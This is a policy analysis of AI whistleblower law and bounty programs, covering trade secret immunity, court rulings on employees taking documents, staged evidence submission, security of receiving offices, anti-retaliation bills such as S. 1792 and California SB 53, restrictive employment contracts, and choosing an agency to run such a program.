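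A company can punish a whistleblower with even a weak trade secret claim if the case lasts long enough. Trade secret cases that reached trial between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 1,124 days, according to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. An AI bounty law should let a judge decide first, based on sworn statements, whether the whistleblower is immune. It should also make the company pay the whistleblower's legal fees if it sued without evidence of an improper disclosure.

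### Dangers that break no law

The immunity doesn't cover an employee who reports a danger they know is legal. If the safety framework in LawAI's biological weapons example allowed the release, the company could sue the engineer for giving the failed test report to the government.

Wilson and colleagues would extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, but only for disclosures to the authorities. Congress would have to make this change, because a state can't cancel a claim under federal trade secret law. LawAI suggests protecting such reports only when they go to a designated office able to handle them securely, which would answer much of the companies' concern. That limit makes sense for reports of dangers that break no law, but an employee reporting a suspected violation should keep the wider choice of officials she already has.

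Until Congress acts, an engineer in this position is safer describing the danger in general terms than sending documents. She could say that the model failed the test and that managers knew, without explaining how the test or the model works.

### How many documents an employee may take

Separately from trade secret law, courts have had to decide when a company may fire or sue an employee for taking documents. Many ask whether she acted reasonably. The Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), a federal appeals decision, lists six factors:

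- how the employee got the documents
- who received them
- what they contained, including how private they were and how relevant to her claim
- why she handed them over
- how much the employer's privacy policy covered
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

Niswander sued over unequal pay and gave her lawyers confidential insurance files that she admitted had nothing to do with pay. She used them to help her remember how the company had retaliated against her. The court ruled against her, and the trial judge had pointed out that she could have taken notes instead.

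The same decision reviews two earlier cases with different outcomes. An employee named O'Day lost his case after he had searched his supervisor's desk at night, copied papers marked as sensitive and shown them to a coworker. Kempcke, a manager at Monsanto, found documents on a computer the company had issued to him and gave them to his lawyer. An appeals court let his claim proceed because he had come across the documents innocently and had not misused them.

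These were discrimination cases, but fraud whistleblowers have faced similar questions. In the Ninth Circuit's *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a False Claims Act whistleblower had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of her employer's data. She chose by file name and "just grabbed the whole folder". The folders contained legal advice, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application that the government had ordered kept secret. The court said that even if it recognized an exception for whistleblowers, she would have to show that taking the documents was "reasonably necessary" to her case. It rejected her contact with government investigators as an excuse for taking so much, and upheld an order that she pay the company's legal fees on its contract claim.

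Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank, did better by choosing documents carefully. His job gave him access to confidential records, and when he gave documents to regulators, the bank sued him. According to the law firm Littler, Erhart said that each document related to a specific allegation he had already raised with his supervisor, and the judge found that the bank had not shown a "wholesale stripping" of its files. Courthouse News reported that the judge also reasoned that if the law lets an employee give documents to the government, the employer can't sue him in tort for doing so.

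A jury later awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025). The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the result more than nine years after the litigation began, in an opinion that does not bind later courts.

Two New Jersey cases show that an employee can be within her rights in a civil suit and still risk prosecution. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright*, the state's highest court upheld a verdict of about $10 million for an employee who had taken confidential personnel documents. The law firm Seyfarth explains that the company could have fired her for taking them, but not because her lawyer used one in a deposition. Five years later, the same court heard the case of Ivonne Saavedra, a school board clerk who gave her lawyer 367 documents for a discrimination suit. The board told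 the county prosecutor, who charged her with theft and official misconduct. Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court's Saavedra Decision Serves as Warning to Employees* reports that the court let the charges stand.

An AI law should give employees a clearer rule than any of these cases do. It should protect an employee who copies a document she was already allowed to open, if she reasonably believes it is evidence and gives it only to the authority or her lawyer. It should not protect someone who breaks into a system or copies whole folders unread. Limiting the number of files would be a poor substitute for this rule, because a single file may hold a model's weights, while a hundred emails may be harmless. The protection should not cover copying weights or other dangerous material of any size.

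### The chips bill's rule on criminal means

The chips bill that the U.S. Senate passed bars awards for information obtained by "any means that violates Federal or State criminal law". The aim of not rewarding crime is sensible. An employee considering using a colleague's password would know that even a perfect report would earn her nothing, and a professional hacker would have no reason to break into chip companies for awards.

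The rule is broad, and the bill doesn't say who decides whether a crime occurred or how strong the proof must be. Commerce could refuse to pay someone who was never charged, whereas the SEC needs a court's finding to do so.

An employer could accuse an honest whistleblower of acquiring information unlawfully. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) advises companies to find out immediately whether the whistleblower had authority to acquire the information, because the federal immunity doesn't cover unlawful acquisition. It cites a case in which a court let a company continue with a claim under the federal computer crime law over a laptop an employee had taken. A chip reseller could tell Commerce that an employee's downloads broke a state computer law, then ask a prosecutor to investigate.

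BofI's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, tried something similar against Erhart. While Erhart's federal case was pending, Garrabrants sued him personally in state court for sending regulators documents that included Garrabrants's private information. According to Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024), a jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502 for invasion of privacy, receiving stolen property and unauthorized access to computer data. A California appeals court later reversed the judgment. The stolen property and computer access claims both rest on criminal statutes, so under a rule like the one in the chips bill, they could have put a large whistleblower award at risk even though the damages were trivial.

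The bill also protects employees from retaliation only for "a lawful act". If an employer persuaded a court that copying a document was a crime, the whistleblower could lose both her award and this protection.

An AI law should deny an award only if a court convicts the whistleblower of a serious crime committed to get the information, such as hacking, burglary or bribery, or if the authority proves such a crime by clear and convincing evidence. The law should state that breaking a company policy or a confidentiality agreement is not enough. The authority should hear the company's accusation against the whistleblower but investigate it separately from the reported violation, so that the company can't use it to delay the case against itself. The chips bill's exceptions for urgent harm, obstruction and the 120-day wait apply even to serious crimes, and an AI law should not extend them that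 far.

### Submitting a report in stages

The authority can reduce whistleblowers' temptation to copy files by collecting most of the evidence itself. In a staged submission, the whistleblower first describes the evidence and says where it is. She then provides details that help investigators recognize it, and the authority obtains the files directly from the company.

| Stage | What the whistleblower provides | What the authority does |
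|---|---|---|
| 1. Written account | What happened, who knew, which records prove it and where they are | Checks the account against public statements and official filings |
| 2. Identifying details | File names, dates, sizes and, where safe, hashes | Plans a request that will find the right records |
| 3. Inspection | Answers to investigators' questions | Inspects the records at the company or obtains them by subpoena |

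This fits the courts' reasonableness test, because the employee preserves the evidence by describing it. It also gives her less reason to copy the folder, since her own copy may not improve her chance of an award if the authority can get the folder itself.

Ordinary records need less caution. For example, a warehouse worker can send a photograph of a shipping label in the first stage, since it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Dangerous material should never go through the portal.

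Suppose a developer's safety framework bars it from releasing a model that scores above 20 percent on a test of biological weapons skills. In March, a new model scores 34 percent. In April, the company releases the model and publishes a summary giving the score as 15 percent. The engineer who ran the test decides to report this to a California bounty program.

Her two-page written account gives the model's internal name, the date of the test, all three percentages and the names of the managers who received the result. It also identifies the folder that holds the test log and describes a message in which one manager suggested publishing a lower number. It leaves out the test questions and the model's answers. Without these, staff can still compare her account with the company's framework and summary and see that it describes both a false statement and a violation of the framework.

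Staff then ask the whistleblower for the log's file name, size and date, which she can note down without copying the file. If the law required developers to file hashes of important test logs, the authority would already have the hash it needs. If not, she could calculate it herself, but doing so on a work computer might leave a trace that identified her. Staff should warn her of this risk and accept the report without a hash if she would rather not take it.

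To protect her identity during the inspection, the authority orders the company to preserve and produce every biological test result from the past year and the related messages. Two specialists with security clearances find the log, check that it matches the hash and read the score. They take away the score and the managers' messages, but not the test questions or the model's answers.

The company might reply that the 34 percent came from a grading error. The specialists would then have to read some of the model's answers. They should do this at the company, on a computer with no network connection, and write down only whether the grading was correct. If they lack the biological expertise to judge, the authority should bring in a cleared expert from a government laboratory rather than email the answers to several universities for comment.

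A federal workplace rule on highly hazardous chemicals, cited by Wilson and colleagues, is a partial precedent for giving safety investigators access to trade secrets. It requires employers to make trade secret information available for accident investigations and compliance audits, but lets employers ask for confidentiality agreements. An AI law would have to give the authority similar access. Under staged submission, investigators without the power to inspect would have a good description of the evidence but could never see it.

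### Paying for usefulness

The size of an award should depend on how much a report helps the authority, not on how many files come with it. Rewarding volume would give every employee a reason to take files in bulk, as Cafasso did. The engineer's two pages could earn the full award if they led investigators to the log, and files that showed nothing new should earn nothing, however many there were.

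The chips bill's four factors for setting an award include usefulness but not the volume of material submitted. However, none of them lowers an award for careless copying. An AI law could reduce awards for whistleblowers who copy many files they have no reason to think relevant, and deny awards to those who move model weights or weapons instructions out of the company. The authority should be lenient if its instructions were unclear or if the whistleblower didn't realize the copied material was dangerous.

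A bounty program should not pay for public leaks. A published file can't be made secret again, and paying for it would encourage the next person to publish first. Publication also warns the company before investigators can secure the evidence. Under the chips bill, a whistleblower can rely on an allegation in the news if she was its source. But her information must still be new to Commerce, so she would probably lose the award if officials happened to read the article before she reported. A clearer rule would exclude any information that she published before submitting it.

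That rule need not make a whistleblower permanently ineligible. If an engineer tells a newspaper that her employer neglected safety, and later sends the authority confidential evidence of a false filing, that evidence is new and useful. She should be able to claim a bounty for it unless her earlier leak spread dangerous material.

International standards support protecting public disclosure when a danger is grave or the authorities have failed to act. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) acknowledges this but recommends against putting such protection in US law, because it would have no precedent there. Even if a legislature does protect public disclosure, it does not need to pay bounties for it.

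### If the company destroys the evidence

The main objection to staged submission is that it leaves the evidence with the suspect. A manager who heard about the investigation could delete the test log, and the engineer would have only her own testimony. If she had copied the log, the authority could have used it.

The first defense against the destruction of evidence is to act quickly. As soon as staff find a report credible, they should be able to order the company to preserve broad categories of records. They could send the same order to the company's cloud provider, perhaps a few hours earlier, so that a copy is safe before the managers know. If staff have good reason to expect the company to destroy records, they should ask a judge for a search warrant and give the company no notice. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can already bring up to 20 years in prison. A state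 program should have its own penalty and should let a court assume that deleted records would have supported the whistleblower's account.

The second defense is a sealed deposit. The employee gives copies of a few important documents to her lawyer, who keeps them encrypted and releases them only to the authority. The federal immunity allows disclosure to a lawyer, but a court order could still stop an AI whistleblower from giving her evidence to the authority. In the Unum case, the judge ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand all the documents to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to third parties without permission.

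The law should therefore authorize sealed deposits and bar courts from ordering their return or destruction until the authority has had time to examine them, perhaps 60 days. The company could still ask a judge to check that the lawyer is storing them securely.

The deposit should exclude dangerous material because a lawyer's office is not a safe place to keep it. The engineer could deposit the managers' messages and a page showing the score, and leave the model's answers where they were. If the only proof was itself dangerous, she should call the authority on a secure line and ask for an immediate inspection. Some evidence will still disappear, and some companies will escape fines as a result, but encouraging employees to take weapons instructions home would be worse.

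### Lessons from classified and nuclear programs

Governments have long had to receive reports too sensitive for ordinary mail. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and related laws, a US intelligence employee or contractor can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an internal watchdog cleared to read the evidence. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has 7 days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If it doesn't, the whistleblower can still contact the committees, but must first get instructions on how to do so securely.

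A bounty program for AI could copy the idea of giving instructions before receiving evidence. A whistleblower would tell the authority, in general terms, that her evidence was dangerous, and a specialist would explain what to do next.

The intelligence channel also lets a single official hold back a complaint, which an AI law should prevent. In 2019, an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back for weeks. If the head of the AI authority misses a deadline, a second office with the same security should receive the report automatically.

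The intelligence channel pays no awards. The closest precedent for paying them is a 1955 law, since broadened and now called the Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act (50 U.S.C. 47a and following). It offers up to $500,000 for original information about the illegal manufacture, acquisition, import, export or diversion of atomic weapons or the plutonium and enriched uranium used to make them.

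The act pays for information that leads the government to the material. An informant can earn the reward by giving the address of a warehouse where smugglers have hidden uranium, and has no reason to carry the uranium to a government office. A report that a stolen model is running in a particular data center should earn a reward in the same way.

Rewards under the act also don't depend on a fine, so an informant can be paid even if the smugglers have no money. Foreign informants and their immediate families can receive permanent residence if senior officials agree that admitting them is in the public interest. This goes further than the S visas suggested earlier for witnesses to chip smuggling and would suit a foreign engineer who reported a stolen model.

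The act is a poor model in other respects. The Attorney General decides whether to pay and how much, the President must approve any reward of $50,000 or more, and no court can review the decision. Inflation has also eroded most of the value of the maximum reward, which was worth about $6 million in today's money when Congress set it. An AI law should adjust any fixed award for inflation and let whistleblowers appeal to judges who can review secret evidence in private.

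### Securing the receiving office

Companies will resist inspections less if the authority can keep their information confidential. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal law, appears to bar federal employees from revealing such information unless the law authorizes it. But Written Description (2022) describes law professor Christopher Morten's argument that agencies have more freedom to publish than most people assume. The Act doesn't bind state employees, so a state bounty program would need a similar rule.

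The chips bill's confidentiality clause protects information that could identify the whistleblower but doesn't specifically cover trade secrets or dangerous material. It allows Commerce to share identifying information with other agencies, self-regulatory organizations and foreign police, and lets the Secretary decide what confidentiality promises the foreign police must make. An AI law should require any recipient to have security as good as the authority's own, and let the authority describe a danger to another agency without passing on the underlying files.

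Legal duties don't stop hackers. In 2016, intruders broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and stole unpublished earnings reports. The SEC later said traders had used them to make more than $4 million. An AI authority would attract more capable thieves, including foreign intelligence services, because they might learn from a single report which company had lost control of its weights or which of its defenses had failed.

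The safest policy is for the program to hold as little sensitive information as possible. The portal should accept text and a few ordinary documents, with a size limit far too small for model weights. Staff should move new reports to a separate network, store whistleblowers' names apart from their reports, and delete trade secrets once the case and any appeals are over. They should never paste a report into an outside company's chatbot, especially one made by the developer under investigation.

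Ganz and Koch say that agencies receiving AI reports need both confidentiality systems and access to technical experts. Confidentiality depends partly on expertise, because a clerk without technical training might forward a working exploit to colleagues to ask what it is. Intake staff should be able to recognize dangerous material and reach a specialist at any hour.

Some people will send dangerous material despite the warnings. The first person to notice should stop reading, isolate the file and call the specialist, who can decide whether to destroy it or move it to a secure government laboratory. Staff should then ask the whistleblower whether she has other copies and help her dispose of them safely. She is more likely to answer truthfully if the law guarantees that she will not lose the award over an honest mistake that she promptly corrects.

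## Protecting the people who report

A company can dismiss an employee within hours of learning that she reported it, but an award takes years. If an authority took two years to win its case and two and a half more to rule on the award (roughly the CFTC's average for that stage), the whistleblower would wait four and a half years for money she might never receive. Meanwhile she would have to pay rent and lawyers, and her visa might depend on her job. Protection from retaliation has to support her through those years. It also has to cover people whose accurate reports never lead to a fine, since they get no award.

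### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025. It would forbid employers to fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for a lawful report about AI. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, so a hospital technician who reported a dangerous diagnostic model would have the same rights as an engineer at OpenAI.

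The bill protects reports of "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. The bill protects an employee who reasonably believes what she reports, even if she turns out to be wrong.

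These definitions would protect many warnings about lawful conduct. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Under the bill, an employee could take such a warning to a regulator without identifying a law the company had broken, provided the danger was specific enough. The employee could also report weak security before anyone stole a model. In California, by contrast, even the theft of a model is not a reportable incident until someone is hurt.

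The bill still leaves several gaps:

- A breach of state law, such as California's SB 53, is not an AI violation unless it also involves a breach of federal law or an unanswered danger.
- The security provision covers only systems that were state of the art at the time of the lapse, although an older model may still help someone make a weapon.
- Employees may report to regulators, police, Congress and people inside the company with authority to act, but the bill doesn't mention embedded evaluators.
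- Outside researchers who test models without pay get no protection. A company could respond to an unwelcome finding by suspending their accounts.
- The bill has no rule for reports that are part of someone's job. Ganz and Koch warn that a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a failed test was merely doing her work.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including her lawyer's fees.

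The bill's deadlines could mislead workers who face retaliation. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, and a worker must first file a complaint with the Secretary. The bill sends those complaints through the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers only 90 days to file. An engineer who waited a year because she believed she had six could lose her case. Congress should write a longer complaint deadline into the bill. Ganz and Koch recommend at least three years for retaliation claims.

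The bill offers no award to people who report, either from a fund or as a share of a fine. It provides double back pay only to those who have suffered retaliation, so an employee who reports a serious violation and keeps her job would receive nothing.

Employees could not sign away their rights under the bill, and employers could not make them go through arbitration before seeking relief. But the ban on waivers covers only the rights in the bill. If Congress added an award, it would have to extend the ban to cover it. Otherwise, companies could ask departing staff to give up future awards in return for severance pay.

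### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labor and health, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It credits the amendment with adding contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

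In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. The bill was still pending in early November.

The amendment's prospects are also poor. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's defense bill with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. The proposals that Lau and colleagues listed as circulating in November all concerned chips. Like the chips bill, Grassley's bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

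The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, contained a second set of protections. It would also make large developers report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the two representatives later split the draft into separate bills for different House committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act in July. Anyone relying on the draft's whistleblower protections would need to check which of the new bills, if any, contains them.

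The draft could also weaken existing protections. For three years, it would override state laws on how developers build AI models, and Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. SB 53's whistleblower rules could then disappear along with its reporting duties. Trahan has since worked on a version that would override only weaker state laws. A simpler safeguard would exempt whistleblower protections from any federal override.

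### Protections already in force

Until Congress acts, an employee's protection depends on where she works, what her job is and what she reports.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk | Most engineers and all contractors |
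| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Breaches of any law or regulation | Dangers that break no law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, volunteers and others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Dangers that break no law; remedies differ by country |

The two California laws partly fill each other's gaps. Suppose an engineer on a developer's advertising team discovers that a published risk summary is false. SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover her, because managing safety risks is not part of her job. But publishing a false summary violates SB 53, so she can rely on section 1102.5, which protects employees who report any legal violation to the government or a manager. Section 1102.5 also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job.

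Neither law would protect her if she reported a danger that broke no law. A safety researcher could report one under SB 53, but only if the danger could reach the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A model that might help someone kill 20 people would fall below it. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the one state that protects more than reports of illegal conduct, but Illinois also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers.

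Some employees of AI developers already have federal protection for such reports because their employers sell to the government. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) describes two statutes that protect employees of federal contractors and subcontractors. These employees can report misconduct connected with a contract. They can also report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, apparently even if it is unrelated to the contract. They can take the report to Congress, and their employer can't make them waive these rights. The statutes don't apply to intelligence agencies, and they don't protect employees of developers with no federal contract or grant.

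A new executive order may make these employees more hesitant. On November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. Contractors that don't comply could lose their contracts. The order can't remove employees' statutory rights, but a nervous manager might wrongly tell staff they need permission to speak to a congressional committee. No court has decided whether a company that punished a whistleblower on White House instructions would have a defense.

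The EU directive covers more people than any of these American laws. It protects unpaid volunteers, and relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of someone else's report. The authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within 7 days and give substantive feedback within 3 months. In some urgent cases, the directive also protects people who go to the press.

Since August 2026, the directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had already opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. A whistleblower can use it to report and exchange messages with the staff anonymously. But neither the tool nor the directive provides for awards, and each EU country decides what compensation a victim of retaliation can get. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool to report a breach of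 the AI Act, but she would probably have to rely on American law if her employer then fired her.

### Contracts that keep staff silent

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to choose between nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned and his freedom to criticize the company. He put the money at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

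A nondisclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism even when it is based on public facts. Private AI companies can enforce both agreements without going to court, because their employees can't sell shares on a stock exchange. Employees usually wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges, and the company can threaten to exclude critics from it.

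This kind of threat can greatly increase the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile. The researcher in the earlier example expected that exposure would cost her $3 million, and she needed a $30 million fine to break even. If exposure would also cost her $2 million in equity, she would need a $50 million fine.

Grassley's bill covers the terms of "post-employment", so it might forbid a company to take back equity in retaliation, but a court could decide that the value of shares in a private company is too speculative to compensate. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. Doubled back pay for one year would be about $480,000 to $620,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Sayidali and colleagues propose one sentence defining equity clawbacks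 as retaliation. A second sentence should include equity in back pay.

The bill also does little for an employee who is still deciding whether to report. A court would refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against her protected report, but the company could still ask everyone to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO report, which found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

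### SEC Rule 21F-17

SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalize a company for the wording of such an agreement even if nobody stayed silent because of it.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to use this rule against OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up whistleblower awards. They also said the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It is unclear whether the SEC took the complaint any further.

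Penalties for breaking the rule have grown since the SEC began enforcing it. The first company charged, the engineering firm KBR, paid $130,000 in 2015. In fiscal 2024 the SEC brought a record number of cases, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and one of them ended in an $18 million penalty. They acknowledge that companies still write such agreements because the agreements still work.

For AI, the rule's main weakness is that it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A contract that stopped an engineer from telling California officials about a dangerous model would not violate the rule. SB 53 forbids such contracts, but only for the safety staff it covers. A standard clause in federal contracts bars confidentiality agreements that restrict reports of waste, fraud or abuse to designated investigators, but a report about a model's capabilities would rarely fall into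 those categories.

An AI bounty law should therefore have its own version of Rule 21F-17. It should forbid developers to offer, enforce or threaten to enforce any term that restricts people from reporting to the authority, makes their pay or share sales depend on silence, or waives their right to an award. The authority should be able to fine the developer for each illegal agreement, so at $10,000 each, a company that had 2,000 people sign one would owe $20 million. The law should also make developers tell former staff that the old terms no longer bind them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements would still stop employees from giving secrets to competitors.

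### Anonymity in a small team

The SEC accepts anonymous reports, but an anonymous whistleblower who wants an award must use a lawyer. The lawyer verifies her identity, keeps a signed copy of her report and passes on the staff's questions. She must reveal her identity to the SEC before it will pay her. The chips bill would also let her stay anonymous until that point, but would not require a lawyer. An AI bounty program could do the same by giving each anonymous whistleblower a private code when she reports, which she could later use to prove the report was hers.

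A lawyer is still useful, because keeping a name secret doesn't help much if the details in the report point to one person. Suppose six people saw a failed test. If the report quotes a message that only two of them received, the company can narrow the source to those two. If it also describes a meeting that one of the two missed, the company can identify the source.

The whistleblower's lawyer or the authority's staff should go through the report with her and make sure that nothing the company might see contains details that could identify her. She should also avoid opening files that she doesn't normally use, because the company's access logs may record it. These precautions can't guarantee secrecy. If the case goes to trial, the authority may need her testimony, and the company may have a right to know who is accusing it. Staff should explain this before she sends her report.

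Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employee generally has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had reported. A manager who guesses that she did can fire her, give another reason, and deny having suspected her. Under Grassley's bill, she would also lose what was left of her anonymity by seeking relief, because the Labor Department would notify her employer of the complaint.

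The law can reduce this problem by letting the authority confirm to a judge, in private, when she reported and what she said. The judge could then compare the timing with the company's actions. Ganz and Koch would also protect anyone an employer believes is a whistleblower. In the example, that would cover the five colleagues who reported nothing but might lose their jobs because a manager guessed wrong.

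### Blacklisting, visas and the cost of waiting

Grassley's bill forbids blacklisting, but only by employers that pay the person for work. The ban therefore wouldn't cover a rival developer that refused to hire a whistleblower, and the developer wouldn't have to give her a reason. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting job applicants too. That would help an applicant who obtained a recruiter's email calling her a troublemaker, but few people will find such clear proof.

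A better remedy is to make the company that retaliated pay the whistleblower for the earnings she is likely to lose as well as those she has already lost. An award also helps, because she can collect it without proving why nobody will hire her.

Employees on work visas face a much shorter deadline. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Under Grassley's bill she might have to wait 180 days before she could sue, and by then she could have been abroad for four months. Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe the conduct they reported took place.

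Only the federal government can grant that permission. A state program could help by letting a judge quickly order the company to keep the whistleblower employed while her case continues, which would usually preserve her visa as well as her income. Ganz and Koch propose that courts issue these orders when there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and that the orders stay in effect during an appeal. If she and the company can no longer work together, the company could keep her on paid leave.

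A whistleblower also faces legal costs long before any compensation. Grassley's bill would make the employer pay her lawyer only if she won. Koch's organization, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, offers defense grants and helps insiders find lawyers, some of whom work for free. But an employee can't count on a charity having enough money when she needs it. The organization also lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

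An AI bounty program should provide interim support of its own. If it paid ten whistleblowers who had lost their jobs $10,000 a month for up to a year, the annual cost would be at most $1.2 million, about a quarter of what the developer fee suggested earlier would raise. The authority should pay only after finding the report credible. It could deduct the money from any later award but should not ask for repayment if the case fails, unless the whistleblower lied. In France, a judge can instead order the employer to advance a whistleblower's legal costs, and her living expenses if reporting has badly damaged her finances.

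A large developer could treat all these payments as an ordinary business expense. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend basing fines for retaliation on the company's revenue and imposing criminal penalties on the managers responsible. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a fine of even 0.1 percent would be $5 million.

### Reports made to avoid dismissal

Employers worry that poor performers will use whistleblower laws to keep their jobs. An engineer who expects to be fired on Friday could send a report on Thursday and then call the dismissal retaliation.

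Most laws protect a whistleblower who had a reasonable belief in what she reported. Ganz and Koch define this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same circumstances. An engineer who reported a false test score, knowing that colleagues had already corrected it, would have no protection. If the evidence supported her report, she would be protected even if she sent it to save her job, since a warning about a dangerous model is just as useful from someone who is about to be fired.

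A good-faith test protects an employee who reports honestly, even if she has badly misread the evidence, but it invites the company to argue about her motives. That is a particular problem in a bounty program, where every whistleblower has a possible financial motive. Reasonable belief is the better test for protection from retaliation, as long as the law judges an engineer by what she could see at the time and not by what investigators later discovered.

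Protected employees can still be fired for reasons unrelated to their reports. Under the standard that Ganz and Koch recommend, which Grassley's bill adopts through the aviation law, the employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal, but the company wins if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If it had warned the engineer in writing about her work in January and March, and she first reported in June, those warnings would be strong evidence. Criticisms that managers wrote after learning of her report should count for much less.

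California makes an employee's retaliation case easier to prove by presuming retaliation if the company punishes her within 90 days of her report, and Ganz and Koch would copy this for AI. The company must be able to rebut the presumption, since otherwise any report would guarantee 90 days of job security. The presumption would matter most where the two sides disagree about what happened. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her objections had counted as a protected report, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired her without them.

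## Running the office from first report to payment

A well-drafted bounty law can still fail if the office loses reports, leaves them unread for a year or never brings a case. The legislature has to choose who runs the program, set a deadline for each step and fund enough staff to meet them.

### Choosing a host

At least six kinds of organization could run an AI bounty program.

| Host | Power to compel evidence | Technical skill | Independence | Ability to fine |
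|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency | Strong on exports | Good on chips, limited on AI models | Weak, since it answers to the Commerce Secretary | Up to twice the value of the transaction |
| Securities regulator | Strong on securities cases | Good on accounts, limited on AI models | Moderate, since the President picks the chair | Large, if the company misled investors |
| State attorney general | Subpoenas and lawsuits, harder to use outside the state | Would have to hire or borrow experts | Independent of Washington, but usually elected | Low under current AI statutes, and a court decides |
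| Dedicated AI agency | Whatever the law grants | Potentially the best | Depends on how the law protects its head | Whatever the law grants |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models | Specialized in AI models | Part of the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Private fund | None | Could hire experts | Independent of government, dependent on donors | None |

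The Bureau of Industry and Security is the natural agency to handle reports about smuggled chips, because it already investigates and fines exporters. But it would struggle to judge whether a developer had tested a model honestly.

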